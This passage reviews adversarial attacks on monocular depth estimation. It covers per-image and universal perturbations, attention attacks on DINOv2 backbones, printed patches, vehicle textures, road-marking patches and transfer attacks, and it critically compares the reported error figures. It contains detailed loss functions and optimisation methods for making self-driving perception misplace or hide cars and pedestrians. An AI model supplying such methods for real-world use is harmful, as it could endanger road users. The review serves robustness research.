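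Zhang and colleagues suggest that more accurate models are more vulnerable, since ResNet-50 had the lowest clean error and the highest error under attack. The evidence is weak. ResNet-18 was more accurate than VGG-16 but had a smaller error under the iterated attack. ResNet-101 fits the pattern only because it had the highest clean error, which is odd for the deepest network and may mean its training went less well.

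In one KITTI image, Zhang and colleagues tried to change the predicted depth of a single car, which the model had placed at 11.4 metres. The lowest depth they reached was 4.4 metres and the highest was 80.8. The attack therefore moved the car only about 60% of the way to the camera, although they describe it as moving an object to an arbitrary distance. In the published depth maps, a pole near the car keeps its shape, but the study gives no average error for the background, so it is unclear how well the attack preserved the rest of the scene in the other images.

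### One perturbation for every image

The attacks above require a separate optimisation for each image. To build a universal attack, which uses a single perturbation for all images, Zhang and colleagues started with random noise and went through 17,913 training images in small batches. On each batch they ran the attack for several steps, averaged the resulting changes across the images, and added a fraction of that average to the shared perturbation. After two passes through the data, they tested the perturbation on the validation set.

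Universal perturbations had a much weaker effect than perturbations computed for each image. When Zhang and colleagues used a depth loss alone, the three networks they tested had errors of 6.0 to 7.5 metres. They then attacked a street-scene segmentation network at the same time, giving equal weight to the two gradients. With momentum, this raised the errors to between 8.6 and 9.8 metres. The best universal result added 5.6 metres to ResNet-50's clean error, compared with 38.1 metres for a perturbation computed for each image.

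Zhang and colleagues suggest that segmentation helps because it adds information about what the objects are. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the segmentation network weakened the I-FGSM version of the attack on all three depth networks. The benefit seems to depend on the optimiser, and they don't explain why.

Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, tried to make universal perturbations stronger by attacking the network's internal features instead of its output. They trained a second network to turn random noise into a perturbation. For each attacked layer $l$, they multiplied the features of the clean image by those of the attacked image, giving $F_l$, and minimised

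$$L_{\text{dfa}}=\sum_l W_l\log\big[1+\operatorname{Var}(F_l)\big],$$

where $W_l$ is a weight for the layer. A low variance means that no feature stands out from the rest, so the decoder has little to build a depth map from. The loss needs no measured depth.

Mathew and colleagues tested six self-supervised networks on KITTI. With a perturbation scale of 0.01, no network's error rose by more than about 3%. At 0.05, Monodepth2's error doubled from 4.9 to 9.8 metres, while the older Monodepth's rose from 5.2 to 6.8. At 0.1, the two errors reached 13.5 and 12.1 metres. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.05 corresponds to about 13 on a 0 to 255 scale, close to the 16 that Zhang and colleagues allowed. At 0.05, the six networks' errors range from 6.5 to about 11 metres, similar to Zhang and colleagues' universal results. Two quite different losses therefore worked about equally well, which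 suggests that having to use one pattern for every image is mostly what limits the attacks.

### Rewriting the scene

Wong and colleagues asked how precisely an attacker can choose the whole depth map. For a target map $d^t$ and a perturbation $v$, their loss is the absolute relative error with the target in place of the true depth:

$$\ell=\frac{\|f(x+v)-d^t\|_1}{d^t}.$$

Without the division, distant parts of the scene would dominate the loss whenever the attacker rescales everything by the same percentage.

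They compared this loss with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack designed for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a category to each pixel. DAG both pushes the prediction away from the original answer and pulls it towards the target. That works for categories because their probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of "car" leaves more for "road". Depth has no such constraint, and the prediction can keep moving away from the original after it has passed the target.

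A single pixel is enough to see the problem. Suppose the original depth is 20 metres, the target is 22, and the attacker minimises the squared distance to the target minus the squared distance to the original:

$$(d-22)^2-(d-20)^2=84-4d.$$

This expression decreases without bound as $d$ grows, so its minimum is not at 22 metres. With absolute differences instead of squares, the objective is flat beyond 22 metres, so minimizing it does not correct a prediction that has overshot. Wong and colleagues found that DAG consistently left larger errors than their own loss.

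Their update also differs from the sign methods by subtracting the gradient itself, multiplied by a learning rate, and then clipping the result. Pixels with small gradients barely change, and the perturbations concentrate along object boundaries and on the road. However, the learning rate needs tuning. The best value for Monodepth2 ranged from 0.1 at the smallest perturbation budget to 5 at the largest.

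Each attack took 500 steps and about 12 seconds per image on a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. Using 800 or 1,000 steps made little difference. With a budget of 0.02, the attack made Monodepth2 predict that the scene was 5% or 10% closer or farther, to within about 0.5%. When the attack rescaled the scene by 30%, the error was about 1%. At 45%, the mean error was still below 2%, but results varied much more from image to image.

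These changes were very hard to see. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images, 20 of which included an image attacked at the largest budget. On average, each person spotted one of the 20.

#### Changing or removing objects

Changing only part of the scene was harder. When the target was a 10% change in depth, the attack came within about 1% for vehicles and vegetation but missed by about 6% for people and traffic signs. If the 6% error covers the object alone, the attack achieved less than half of the intended change.

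To remove an object, Wong and colleagues replaced its depths with values interpolated from the predicted depths along its outline. In their examples, the attack made cyclists, pedestrians and a car ahead disappear from the depth map. Some of the perturbation fell well outside the object. When they restricted it to the object's pixels, some objects vanished completely and others only partly. When they allowed changes only outside the object, parts of it still disappeared.

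The attacks also moved objects sideways by about 8% of the image and upwards by about 42%, which produced depth maps with cars in the air. The paper's example images show that these removals and movements are possible, but it gives no success rate.

#### Why turning the scene upside down failed

The attacks failed most clearly when they tried to flip the scene vertically. Even with the largest perturbation allowed, the outdoor predictions stayed about 15% from the target, and parts of the road and cars often remained at the bottom of the depth map. Flipping the scene horizontally worked much better, though it took about twice as much perturbation as a 10% change in scale.

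Wong and colleagues then gave Monodepth2 photographs turned upside down. The network still predicted small depths for the lower half, which now showed sky, and large depths for the upper half, which showed the road. This agrees with van Dijk and de Croon's finding that MonoDepth relied on an object's vertical position. The bottom of the image almost always shows nearby road in the driving data, so the network had learned to expect small depths there, and the attack could not fully overcome that expectation.

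Indoors the order reversed, and a vertical flip was easier than a horizontal one for a supervised network trained on NYU Depth v2. Wong and colleagues tested only 20 indoor images because the network was slow. The result still makes sense, since rooms have more varied layouts, which makes height in the image a weaker cue to distance.

Wong and colleagues also took a perturbation that flips the predicted scene horizontally and applied it at 25%, 50% and 75% of its strength. The prediction changed gradually from the original scene to the flipped one. When they summed two perturbations, one that brings the scene closer and one that pushes it away, the effects nearly cancelled. The network therefore responds fairly smoothly over this range, so the gradient at one point is a useful guide to the output nearby, which helps explain why gradient methods work so well here.

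One reviewer of the paper by Wong and colleagues objected that everyone expects white-box attacks to succeed, so showing that they work on depth estimation adds nothing new. That is a fair criticism of the rescaling results. The failed attacks are more informative, because they show which regularities a network has learned too firmly for a small perturbation to override. Another reviewer pointed out that the attack is specific to one image and one model and takes 12 seconds, which is far too slow for live video. Speed matters less for testing a model, since the tester can let the optimisation run as long as needed.

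### Attacks on transformer models

More recent white-box tests often use DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. Developers can freeze this network, called the backbone, and train a small depth "head" on its output. They can also use the same backbone for classification, segmentation and other tasks, so a perturbation that corrupts its features could affect all of them.

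Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, designed an attack on the backbone that needs no knowledge of the task. A transformer divides the image into patches and represents each one as a vector called a token. It then computes an attention matrix,

$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where the matrices $Q$ and $K$ are computed from the tokens and $d_k$ is the length of their vectors. Each row of $A$ states how much one token draws on each of the others. The attack compares the matrix for the clean image with the one for the attacked image, in the last layer, and minimises the overlap between them:

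$$L_{\text{atn}}=\sum_{h}\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r,c}A^{\text{clean}}_{h,r,c}\,A^{\text{adv}}_{h,r,c}.$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism. $N$ is the number of tokens, and the sum over $r$ and $c$ excludes a special token that summarises the whole image. The entries in each row are non-negative and add up to 1, so reducing the overlap moves attention from the patches that mattered most to ones that hardly mattered.

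A second version of the attack pushes the backbone's output vectors away from their clean values, and a third combines both losses. The published formula for the combined loss appears to have a sign error, because minimising it as written would keep the output vectors close to their clean values. The paper's text describes pushing them away, so it is the better guide for reimplementing the attack.

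Silva and colleagues ran their attacks for 250 steps with a budget of 8/255 and measured depth error on NYU Depth v2. The attention attack raised the RMSE from 0.49 to 1.50 metres for the small DINOv2 backbone (ViT-S) and from 0.46 to 1.35 metres for the medium-sized one (ViT-B). Attacking the output vectors was less effective, with errors of 1.44 and 1.07 metres, and combining the two losses was no more effective than attacking attention alone. They suggest that depth depends on spatial relations between patches, which attention encodes. In their tests, classification was easier to disrupt through the output vectors.

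The baseline was DepthPGD, a PGD attack on the depth predictions from *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024). It reached 2.60 metres on ViT-S and 2.74 on ViT-B, well above the attention attack. An attacker with the complete depth model therefore has no reason to prefer the attention attack. The attention attack is useful to someone who knows the backbone but not the head, or who wants a single perturbation to disrupt several tasks.

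Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, caused much larger errors with a smaller budget of 3/255. They ran 50 steps against a depth model with a ViT-S backbone, using RMSE as the loss. PGD raised the error on NYU Depth v2 from 0.55 to 6.41 metres, and the momentum method raised it to 6.28. They also tried the Structure Invariant Attack, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives later processing. It raised the error to 4.11 metres, less than plain PGD, because there was no defence processing the image in this test.

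An error of 6.41 metres is very large for an indoor scene, since most surfaces in a room are only a few metres away and evaluations on NYU Depth v2 usually stop at 10 metres. The attacked model probably predicted close to its maximum depth over much of the image.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* reports far smaller effects on the same backbone family and dataset. With 10 PGD steps at 8/255, the error rose from 0.396 to 0.645 metres for ViT-B and from 0.373 to 0.588 metres for ViT-L.

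| Source | Backbone | Attack | Budget | Clean RMSE (m) | Attacked RMSE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belousov and colleagues | ViT-S | PGD, 50 steps | 3/255 | 0.55 | 6.41 |
| Silva and colleagues | ViT-S | DepthPGD | 8/255 | 0.49 | 2.60 |
| Silva and colleagues | ViT-S | Attention, 250 steps | 8/255 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Silva and colleagues | ViT-B | DepthPGD | 8/255 | 0.46 | 2.74 |
| Silva and colleagues | ViT-B | Attention, 250 steps | 8/255 | 0.46 | 1.35 |
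| *Test-Time Defense* | ViT-B | PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 0.396 | 0.645 |
| *Test-Time Defense* | ViT-L | PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 0.373 | 0.588 |

For ViT-B at 8/255, DepthPGD added 2.28 metres of error, about nine times the 0.25 metres added by the 10-step attack. Both attacks had the same budget, so the budget can't explain the difference, and across the whole table the largest error occurred at the smallest budget. The number of steps is one likely cause. The choice of loss may be another, since the 10-step attack maximised absolute error, which gives a pixel the same weight however large its error, whereas a squared loss gives more weight to pixels with larger errors. The depth heads may also have differed.

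### Are newer models harder to attack?

The table gives little reason to think so. The strongest result should count most, because a successful attack shows directly that the model is vulnerable, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues needed a budget of 16/255 to raise ResNet-50's error tenfold. Belousov and colleagues made ViT-S, a small transformer, fail almost completely at 3/255, raising its error nearly twelvefold. The comparison is rough because one model was tested on images of streets and the other on images of rooms, and because PGD ran for 50 steps against 20.

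Larger backbones don't seem to be much safer. DepthPGD did slightly more damage to ViT-B than to ViT-S. The 10-step attack did slightly less damage to ViT-L than to ViT-B, but it was too weak to show whether the larger backbone is more robust. Belousov and colleagues compared all three sizes on image retrieval, where every attack cut the average precision from above 84% to below 1.6% regardless of size. This is strong evidence about the backbones, but the experiment didn't test depth estimation.

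Silva and colleagues review studies of classifiers that found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, perhaps because they rely less on fine detail, and others that found no difference when both had the same training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that seven self-supervised models were generally more robust than a supervised one on ImageNet classification. Such advantages can still be too small to matter against a strong white-box attack on depth estimation.

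These transformer experiments used small heads on DINOv2 backbones. The Depth Anything models also start from DINOv2 weights, but their developers trained the backbone further and added a larger decoder, so the figures don't carry over directly. Anyone with the weights of such a model can test it by running PGD from several random starts and adding steps until the error stops rising.

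## White-box patches and textures for physical scenes

An attacker who puts a pattern in the scene can use any colour within the pattern's limited area, but doesn't know the camera's distance, the viewing angle or the brightness of the daylight in advance. The same pattern has to work across all these conditions.

### Averaging over transformations

The usual method is expectation over transformation (EoT). The attacker simulates the unknown conditions with random changes to the pattern and minimises the average loss over them. Let $P$ be the patch, $x$ a random scene, $t$ a random combination of size, angle and lighting, and $R_t$ the region that the transformed patch covers. The objective is

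$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[L\big(f(x+_{R_t}t(P))\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is low when the attack succeeds. For the printed patch that Yamanaka and colleagues made in 2020, $L$ is the distance between the predicted depth and the chosen depth $C$, added up over the patch:

$$L=\sum_{p\in R_t}\big|f_p(x+_{R_t}t(P))-C\big|.$$

Nobody can compute the average over every possible scene and condition, so each step draws a few at random. In its simplest form, with step size $\eta$, the update is

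$$P\leftarrow P-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_P L\big(f(x_k+_{R_k}t_k(P))\big).$$

Each gradient is computed backwards from the depth map, through the network and the transformation, to the patch's pixels. This is possible because resizing, rotating and brightening are differentiable. If a change to the patch helps the attack at one distance and harms it equally at another, the two gradients cancel. Yamanaka and colleagues made 40 passes through 22,600 street images in batches of 8, for a total of about 113,000 updates.

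One further penalty measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. Another adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera may distort very fine detail.

To measure the effect of the averaging, Cheng, Liang and colleagues trained patches for a car with and without EoT, then placed the car 7 to 35 metres ahead and up to 1 metre to either side. EoT increased the attack's effect by 40.63%, and the mean error stayed above 3 metres at every distance. They also tied the car's vertical position in the image to its size, so a smaller car appeared higher up, as it would on a real road. This probably matters a good deal, because depth networks rely heavily on vertical position.

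These attacks all require white-box access because they compute gradients through the target network. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beware of Road Markings* that this assumption is realistic, since an attacker could rent a car of the same model and reverse-engineer its network. Other physical attacks don't need the target's gradients. *BadPart* builds patches from queries, Kusakabe and colleagues search over projected patterns, and He and colleagues search over lens scratches.

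### Patches that change more than they cover

Yamanaka and colleagues used adversarial patches to attack two networks trained on KITTI, one by Guo and colleagues and one by Lee and colleagues. They present the results as depth maps rather than error figures. Guo's network predicted roughly the intended depth for the patch at various positions and sizes, and a printed copy still worked when they rotated it by 15 degrees either way. The attack was much less effective on Lee's network. A printed patch meant to appear 150 metres away had almost no effect near the bottom of the image, where that network tends to predict small depths, but worked better near the top.

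The errors stayed close to the patch. Yamanaka and colleagues checked this by computing how strongly the estimated depth at each pixel depended on the pixels under the patch. The resulting map closely matched the errors they observed on Guo's network. This seriously limits an attacker who wants to hide a car, because a patch that looks distant to the network doesn't change the estimated depth of the rest of the car.

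Cheng, Liang and colleagues therefore changed the loss to cover the whole object. With $M$ as the object's mask and $x'$ as the scene containing the patched object, they minimised

$$L_a=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[\operatorname{MSE}\big(f(x')^{-1}\odot M,\;0\big)\big].$$

MSE is the mean squared error, so the loss falls as the predicted depths in the mask grow. For a single pixel at predicted depth $D$, the loss is $1/D^2$ and its slope is $-2/D^3$. The slope is therefore 1,000 times steeper at 7 metres than at 70, and the optimiser concentrates on the parts of the object whose predicted depth hasn't yet increased.

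They also let the optimiser choose where on the object the patch goes. A rectangle with sharp edges has no useful gradient with respect to the position of its edges, so they used a soft one. If its edges are at rows $i_1$ and $i_2$ and columns $j_1$ and $j_2$, the mask value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$m_{ij}=\tfrac14\big[1-\tanh(i-i_1)\tanh(i-i_2)\big]\big[1-\tanh(j-j_1)\tanh(j-j_2)\big].$$

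Well inside the rectangle, each bracket is close to 2, so the value is close to 1. Outside, at least one bracket is close to 0. The value changes smoothly across the edges, so gradient descent can move them. A third component, style transfer, makes the pattern resemble rust or dirt.

The team pasted patched objects into 100 KITTI scenes at a distance of 7 metres and tested three related self-supervised networks. With a patch covering one ninth of a vehicle's rear, the mean error over the vehicle was 16.84 metres on Monodepth2, 15.23 on DepthHints and 6.31 on Manydepth. The paper's headline figure of more than 6 metres comes from these results. The figure also holds for pedestrians, but the error for traffic barriers was only 4.54 metres on DepthHints and 3.57 on Manydepth.

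Most of the improvement came from the new whole-object loss. On Monodepth2, a patch in the best fixed position caused an error of 8.47 metres with the older, patch-only loss and 14.95 metres with the new one. Learning the position as well raised the error to 16.84 metres. With the older loss, learning the position reduced the error to 6.38 metres, because that loss gives the optimiser no information about the rest of the car.

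To test 3D object detection, Cheng, Liang and colleagues converted the depth maps into point clouds and passed them to PointPillars, a detector designed for LiDAR. The smallest patch hid the car in 95% of scenes with Monodepth2, 93% with DepthHints and 98% with Manydepth. The success rate was highest with Manydepth even though its depth error was by far the smallest. Detection may depend more on how the car's shape is distorted than on the size of the error. If so, average depth error is a poor predictor of whether the car will disappear.

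#### Putting more weight on the uncovered area

In *APARATE*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) tried to spread the effect further by using different loss terms for the covered and uncovered parts of the object. For a pixel at remaining distance $u$ from the target value, the loss is $u^2$ under the patch and $u$ elsewhere on the object. These terms have slopes $2u$ and 1, so once $u$ falls below 0.5, the uncovered pixels have more influence.

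On Monodepth2, the patch changed 99% of the target area for close objects and 87% for distant ones. The thresholds for counting a pixel as changed were low, at 0.1 for close objects and 0.01 for distant ones, on a disparity scale from 0 at the farthest point in the image to 1 at the nearest. The mean change was 0.55 for close objects and 0.23 for distant ones. Disparity is inversely related to depth, so a change of 0.55 doesn't mean a 55% change in distance. Guesmi and colleagues nevertheless read it that way when they warn that a car at 20 metres might appear to be more than 31 metres away. They also cite a mean error above 14 metres, but their tables contain no errors in metres.

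Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, replaced $u$ with $e^u$ for the uncovered pixels. The slope of $e^u$ is greater than $2u$ for every positive $u$, so an uncovered pixel always has more influence than a covered one with the same remaining error. They also let the optimiser choose among different patch shapes. When the aim was to make a car appear as far away as possible, shape made almost no difference. The error on Monodepth2 was 19.18 metres for both quadrilaterals and rectangles and 19.27 for circles. A rectangle whose shape and position they didn't optimise still reached 16.53 metres, so the loss again accounted for most of the error.

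Zhao and colleagues compared their attack, APARATE, with earlier ones on the same network. APARATE caused an error of 16.68 metres, Cheng, Liang and colleagues' patch 7.19, and Yamanaka and colleagues' patch 1.45. Zhao and colleagues reused published patches that Yamanaka and colleagues had trained against other networks, so the 1.45 metres measures transfer and isn't a fair white-box result. The 7.19 metres is also less than half the error that Cheng, Liang and colleagues reported for the same network and patch size.

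The patches could make a car appear farther away, closer or part of the background, but Zhao and colleagues found it hard to make one appear to shift sideways. Wong and colleagues had produced sideways shifts with perturbations spread over the whole image, so the difficulty may come from the patches' limited area.

### Textures that cover the vehicle

A flat patch on the rear of a car doesn't work when the camera sees the car from the side. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces 3D2Fool, an attack that covers the whole vehicle with a texture instead. The attack optimises a square of 128 × 128 pixels, or 49,152 colour values. It repeats the square, crops the result at random and wraps it around a 3D model of the car. A differentiable renderer then draws the car from a chosen viewpoint, so gradients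 can flow from the depth map back to the square. Random cropping stops the texture from depending on where each part lands, so the same texture also works on other vehicles.

The training images came from CARLA, a driving simulator, with the camera 3 to 15 metres from the car and at any angle around it. Besides the usual changes in lighting, the team simulated glare, shadow, rain and fog.

In CARLA, the texture caused a mean error of 12.75 metres on Monodepth2, 10.31 on DepthHints and 6.78 on Manydepth. On Robustdepth, a network trained with simulated bad weather, the error was only 2.24 metres. On Monodepth2, the estimated depth changed by 10 metres or more for just under half of the car's pixels, although Zheng and colleagues describe the car as vanishing. The error also varied widely with viewpoint. It exceeded 20 metres from the sides, while at some other angles little of the texture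 was visible. Sun and rain reduced the error by less than 4% compared with cloudy weather. Fog increased it, but fog disturbs Monodepth2 even without an attack.

Zheng and colleagues also retrained earlier patches on their own data and spread them over the whole car. APARATE reached 6.88 metres, Yamanaka and colleagues' method 6.14, and Cheng, Liang and colleagues' method 5.62. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite order for the last two. Neither comparison shows which method is better, because Zhao and colleagues used Yamanaka and colleagues' patches against the wrong network, and Zheng and colleagues used flat patches as textures, which their designers didn't intend.

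### Patches on the road

To find which pixels determine an object's predicted depth, Liu, Wu and colleagues first computed the gradient of the object's mean predicted depth with respect to every pixel in the image. In eight networks, three convolutional and five transformer-based, the pixels with the largest gradients included those on the road just in front of the object. This agrees with van Dijk and de Croon's finding that MonoDepth needed the place where an object meets the ground to be visible.

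Their attack, AdvRM, therefore puts the patch on the road and disguises it as a road marking. The objective averages over obstacles $o$ and their placements $\theta$:

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{o,\,\theta}\big[L_a+\lambda L_{\text{st}}\big].$$

The first term, $L_a$, increases the predicted depth of the obstacle, with double weight on pixels whose predicted depth has changed less than average. The second, $L_{\text{st}}$, keeps the patch looking natural and the depth of the road beneath it unchanged, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Because the patch isn't attached to an obstacle, it can affect anything that appears behind it.

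Several of the networks predict only relative depth, so the team measured the change in mean depth as a share of the clean value:

$$\xi_r=\frac{\sum_{p\in M}(\hat D^{\text{attack}}_p-\hat D^{\text{clean}}_p)}{\sum_{p\in M}\hat D^{\text{clean}}_p}.$$

An unknown scale cancels in this ratio, but an unknown shift doesn't, because it appears only in the denominator. This makes the values hard to compare between networks if some of them don't determine the shift.

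The average over eight networks was 1.507, which Liu, Wu and colleagues equate to an obstacle at 12 metres appearing to be at 30. DPT's value of 4.488 raises this average, and the median is about 1.0. Monodepth2 scored 2.485 and Depth Anything 0.497. Patches trained on one kind of obstacle usually worked on others, but on the transformer GLPN, a patch trained on pedestrians had almost no effect on cars or roadblocks.

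AdvRM's original test scenes favoured the attack. The patch was as wide as the lane and about 4.5 metres long, and its far edge lined up with the bottom of the obstacle. In *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues retested AdvRM on 459 KITTI scenes, using the cars, cyclists and pedestrians already in them, including some beside the road. The shift fell to 0.31 on Monodepth2 and 0.04 on Depth Anything. Part of the drop may come from how they reproduced the attack, but a patch in the lane probably also has much less effect on a car parked at the kerb.

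In 2024, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues used road patches for the opposite purpose, to make a clear road look as if it had an obstacle close ahead. They disguised the patches as manhole covers. The relative depth error was 43%.

### Generated objects and switchable patches

Chen and colleagues replaced the optimised pattern with an object drawn by a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. The attack first tests many regions of the scene, using gradients to find where a change would shift the target's depth most. A vision-language model then suggests an object that would look natural there, such as a traffic cone. As the diffusion model draws the object, the attack steers each step with the gradient of

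$$L_{\text{adv}}=\big\|f_M(z)-2f_M(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $f_M$ is the predicted depth of the target and $z$ is the scene with the new object. Added directly, this gradient tends to produce visible noise. Chen and colleagues first multiply it by the Jacobian of the diffusion model, a matrix of its derivatives, which strengthens changes that look like coherent content and weakens the rest.

The factor of 2 in the loss makes the target twice the clean depth, or a relative shift of 1. With four objects, the attack reached 0.59 on Monodepth2, 0.29 on Depth Anything and 0.46 on average over five networks. AdvRM averaged 0.18 in the same scenes. With one object, the new attack averaged 0.14 and did worse than AdvRM on three of the five networks. Its advantage therefore depends on placing several objects, which takes more effort and may attract more attention.

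Objects generated without the adversarial gradient shifted the depth by 0.04 or less in either direction. This control rules out the possibility that any new object near the target would have had the same effect.

An ordinary adversarial patch works on every car that passes. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead optimises one fixed patch to be harmless by default and to mislead the model when a trigger appears, such as coloured light on the patch or a traffic cone beside it. When the patch is on an obstacle, the trigger can make the predicted depth larger or smaller. The method uses gradients, and the team tested it on four depth networks, among other models, in both white-box and black-box settings. Their analysis suggests that each additional goal makes a suitable pattern harder to find.

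Related attacks now target stereo cameras, which should be harder to fool because they measure depth from two views. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* attacks them with a texture covering the whole vehicle. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports printed patches that work against stereo networks and the Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera.

### Printed objects and moving vehicles

Guesmi and colleagues report no test of APARATE with a printed patch. The table compares five other attacks before and after printing. The digital results are for Monodepth2 with a car as the target, and the last two rows give relative shifts instead of metres.

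| Attack | Digital result | Physical result | Physical set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Liang and colleagues | 16.84 m | 7.77 m | Real car on three driving routes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19.18 m | Over 7 m | Car 7 m from the camera |
| Zheng and colleagues | 12.75 m | 10.21 m outdoors, 10.67 m indoors | Model cars at 1:24 scale |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | 1.868 | 1.088 | Printed road and model car at about 1:50 scale |
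| Chen and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.11 | One printed object at a test site |

Every attack was weaker in physical tests than in digital ones, by about a fifth in some cases and more than half in others. These losses don't isolate the effect of printing, because distances and scenes also changed. For example, Cheng, Liang and colleagues kept the car at 7 metres in the digital test, but its distance varied in the road test.

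Their field test is the most realistic of the five. They put the patch on a real car and recorded it on three routes, with turns, shadows and changing light. The 3D detector found the unpatched car in 90.70% of 1,291 frames and the patched car in 5.16% of 1,278. With the patch, the rate ranged from 2.49% to 9.62% across routes. The frames with and without the patch came from separate drives, but traffic or lighting is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The team analysed recorded video, so the test doesn't show whether a self-driving system would have failed to brake.

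Scale models are weaker evidence because they don't reproduce motion blur, haze or the difficulty of covering a real car in printed film. In the 1:50 test, the printed patch was 7 centimetres wide and the camera distance varied by only 6 centimetres, equivalent to 3 metres on a real road. The geometry does carry over, because a small car close to the camera can produce the same image as a large car farther away. The error of about 10 metres on Zheng and colleagues' model cars is therefore an error in the network's predicted depth, which treats the car as full size.

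Chen and colleagues printed full objects and photographed them with a camera on an experimental vehicle. A printed traffic cone shifted a pedestrian's estimated depth by 0.42, and a printed manhole cover shifted a cyclist's by 0.18. The shift for a car was 0.11, which would be about 2 metres at a distance of 20 metres. This is much less alarming than the digital results with four objects.

Weather remains a problem for printed patterns. Zhao and colleagues found that strong light washes out the patch, and that rain, snow and poor visibility greatly weaken it. Zheng and colleagues found that their attack lost little effectiveness in sun and rain, but those results came from a simulator, and they don't report a printed test in rain.

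Another limitation is that Zheng and colleagues, Liu, Wu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all used Monodepth2 for their printed tests. Any results they have for Depth Anything are digital only, and both AdvRM and the generated objects had much less effect on it than on Monodepth2.

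## Transfer attacks from a substitute model

In an untargeted transfer attack, the attacker optimises a perturbation on the substitute network $f_s$, then adds it unchanged to the input of the target network $f_t$:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,y\big),\qquad \text{effect}=L\big(f_t(x+\delta^*),\,y\big)-L\big(f_t(x),\,y\big).$$

The attacker doesn't need measured depth for $y$. Mathew and colleagues, for example, use the network's own prediction on the clean image.

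A single gradient sign step shows why this can work at all. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the two networks' losses. The step moves each colour value by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $g_s$, so the target's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon\sum_i g_{t,i}\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{s,i})=\epsilon\,(2q-1)\,\|g_t\|_1,$$

where $q$ is the share of the target's total absolute slope that lies at values where both gradients have the same sign. A white-box step has $q=1$. If the signs agree only by chance, $q$ is about one half and the loss doesn't rise. At $q=0.6$, the step achieves a fifth of the white-box rise, so the two networks don't have to agree on much.

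Like the white-box version, this estimate holds only near the clean image. An attack with many steps follows the substitute's gradients further from that image without checking whether the target's gradients still point in the same direction.

### What the attacker has to know

A perturbation spread over the whole image has to line up with the target's input pixel by pixel. Pulfer and colleagues note that their attacks fail after resizing or flipping, so an attacker using a similar method would need to know the target's input size and any preprocessing. Patches trained over many sizes and angles should depend less on these details.

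Knowing the training data helps an attacker build a substitute that has learned the same cues. Mathew and colleagues tested whether public data could replace private data by optimising patches on KITTI and pasting them into images from Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. They conclude that public data is enough to attack almost any related model, but this claim is much stronger than their evidence, which consists of example depth maps with no error figures.

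The attacker also gets no feedback from the target, so an attacker with several possible substitutes can't tell which would give the best attack or how many steps to run. A researcher who tries every combination on the target and reports the best one has used information this attacker wouldn't have.

### Four networks with the same training data

Zhang and colleagues attacked each of their four KITTI networks with perturbations computed on the other three. The networks had the same kind of decoder, the same training data and the same input size. The test therefore favours the attacker, who in effect knows nearly everything about the target except its encoder and weights.

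The table gives the RMSE in metres for the momentum attack. Each row is the network that supplied the gradients, and each column is the network under attack, so the diagonal shows white-box results.

| Source of gradients | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.22 | 4.42 | 4.17 | 4.70 |
| ResNet-18 | 32.37 | 11.60 | 16.70 | 9.63 |
| VGG-16 | 9.00 | 36.23 | 12.52 | 8.26 |
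| ResNet-50 | 10.51 | 10.40 | 38.37 | 8.54 |
| ResNet-101 | 9.08 | 9.00 | 11.66 | 24.52 |

Attacks transferred best from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, where the error rose to 4.0 times its clean value, compared with 10.1 times for the strongest direct attack. For every other pair of models, the error rose to between 1.3 and 3.0 times its clean value across all three gradient attacks.

Similarity in design did not reliably predict how well an attack would transfer. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 did more damage to VGG-16 than to ResNet-101, although the two ResNets have similar designs. Transfer also depended on direction. The error was 16.70 metres from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 but only 10.51 metres the other way. The choice of target seems to matter at least as much as its similarity to the substitute. ResNet-50 had the highest error of any target whichever other network supplied the gradients,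 and ResNet-101 usually had the lowest, as they did under direct attack.

The published results for transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-18 and from ResNet-101 to VGG-16 are identical to two decimal places for all three attacks, so one set is probably a copying error.

#### Strong attacks that transfer badly

The methods differ in their average results over the four direct attacks and over the twelve transfers. The last column gives the error added by transfer as a share of the error added by direct attack.

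| Attack | Direct RMSE (m) | Transferred RMSE (m) | Share of added error kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 11.79 | 9.75 | 72% |
| I-FGSM, iterated | 34.99 | 8.76 | 14% |
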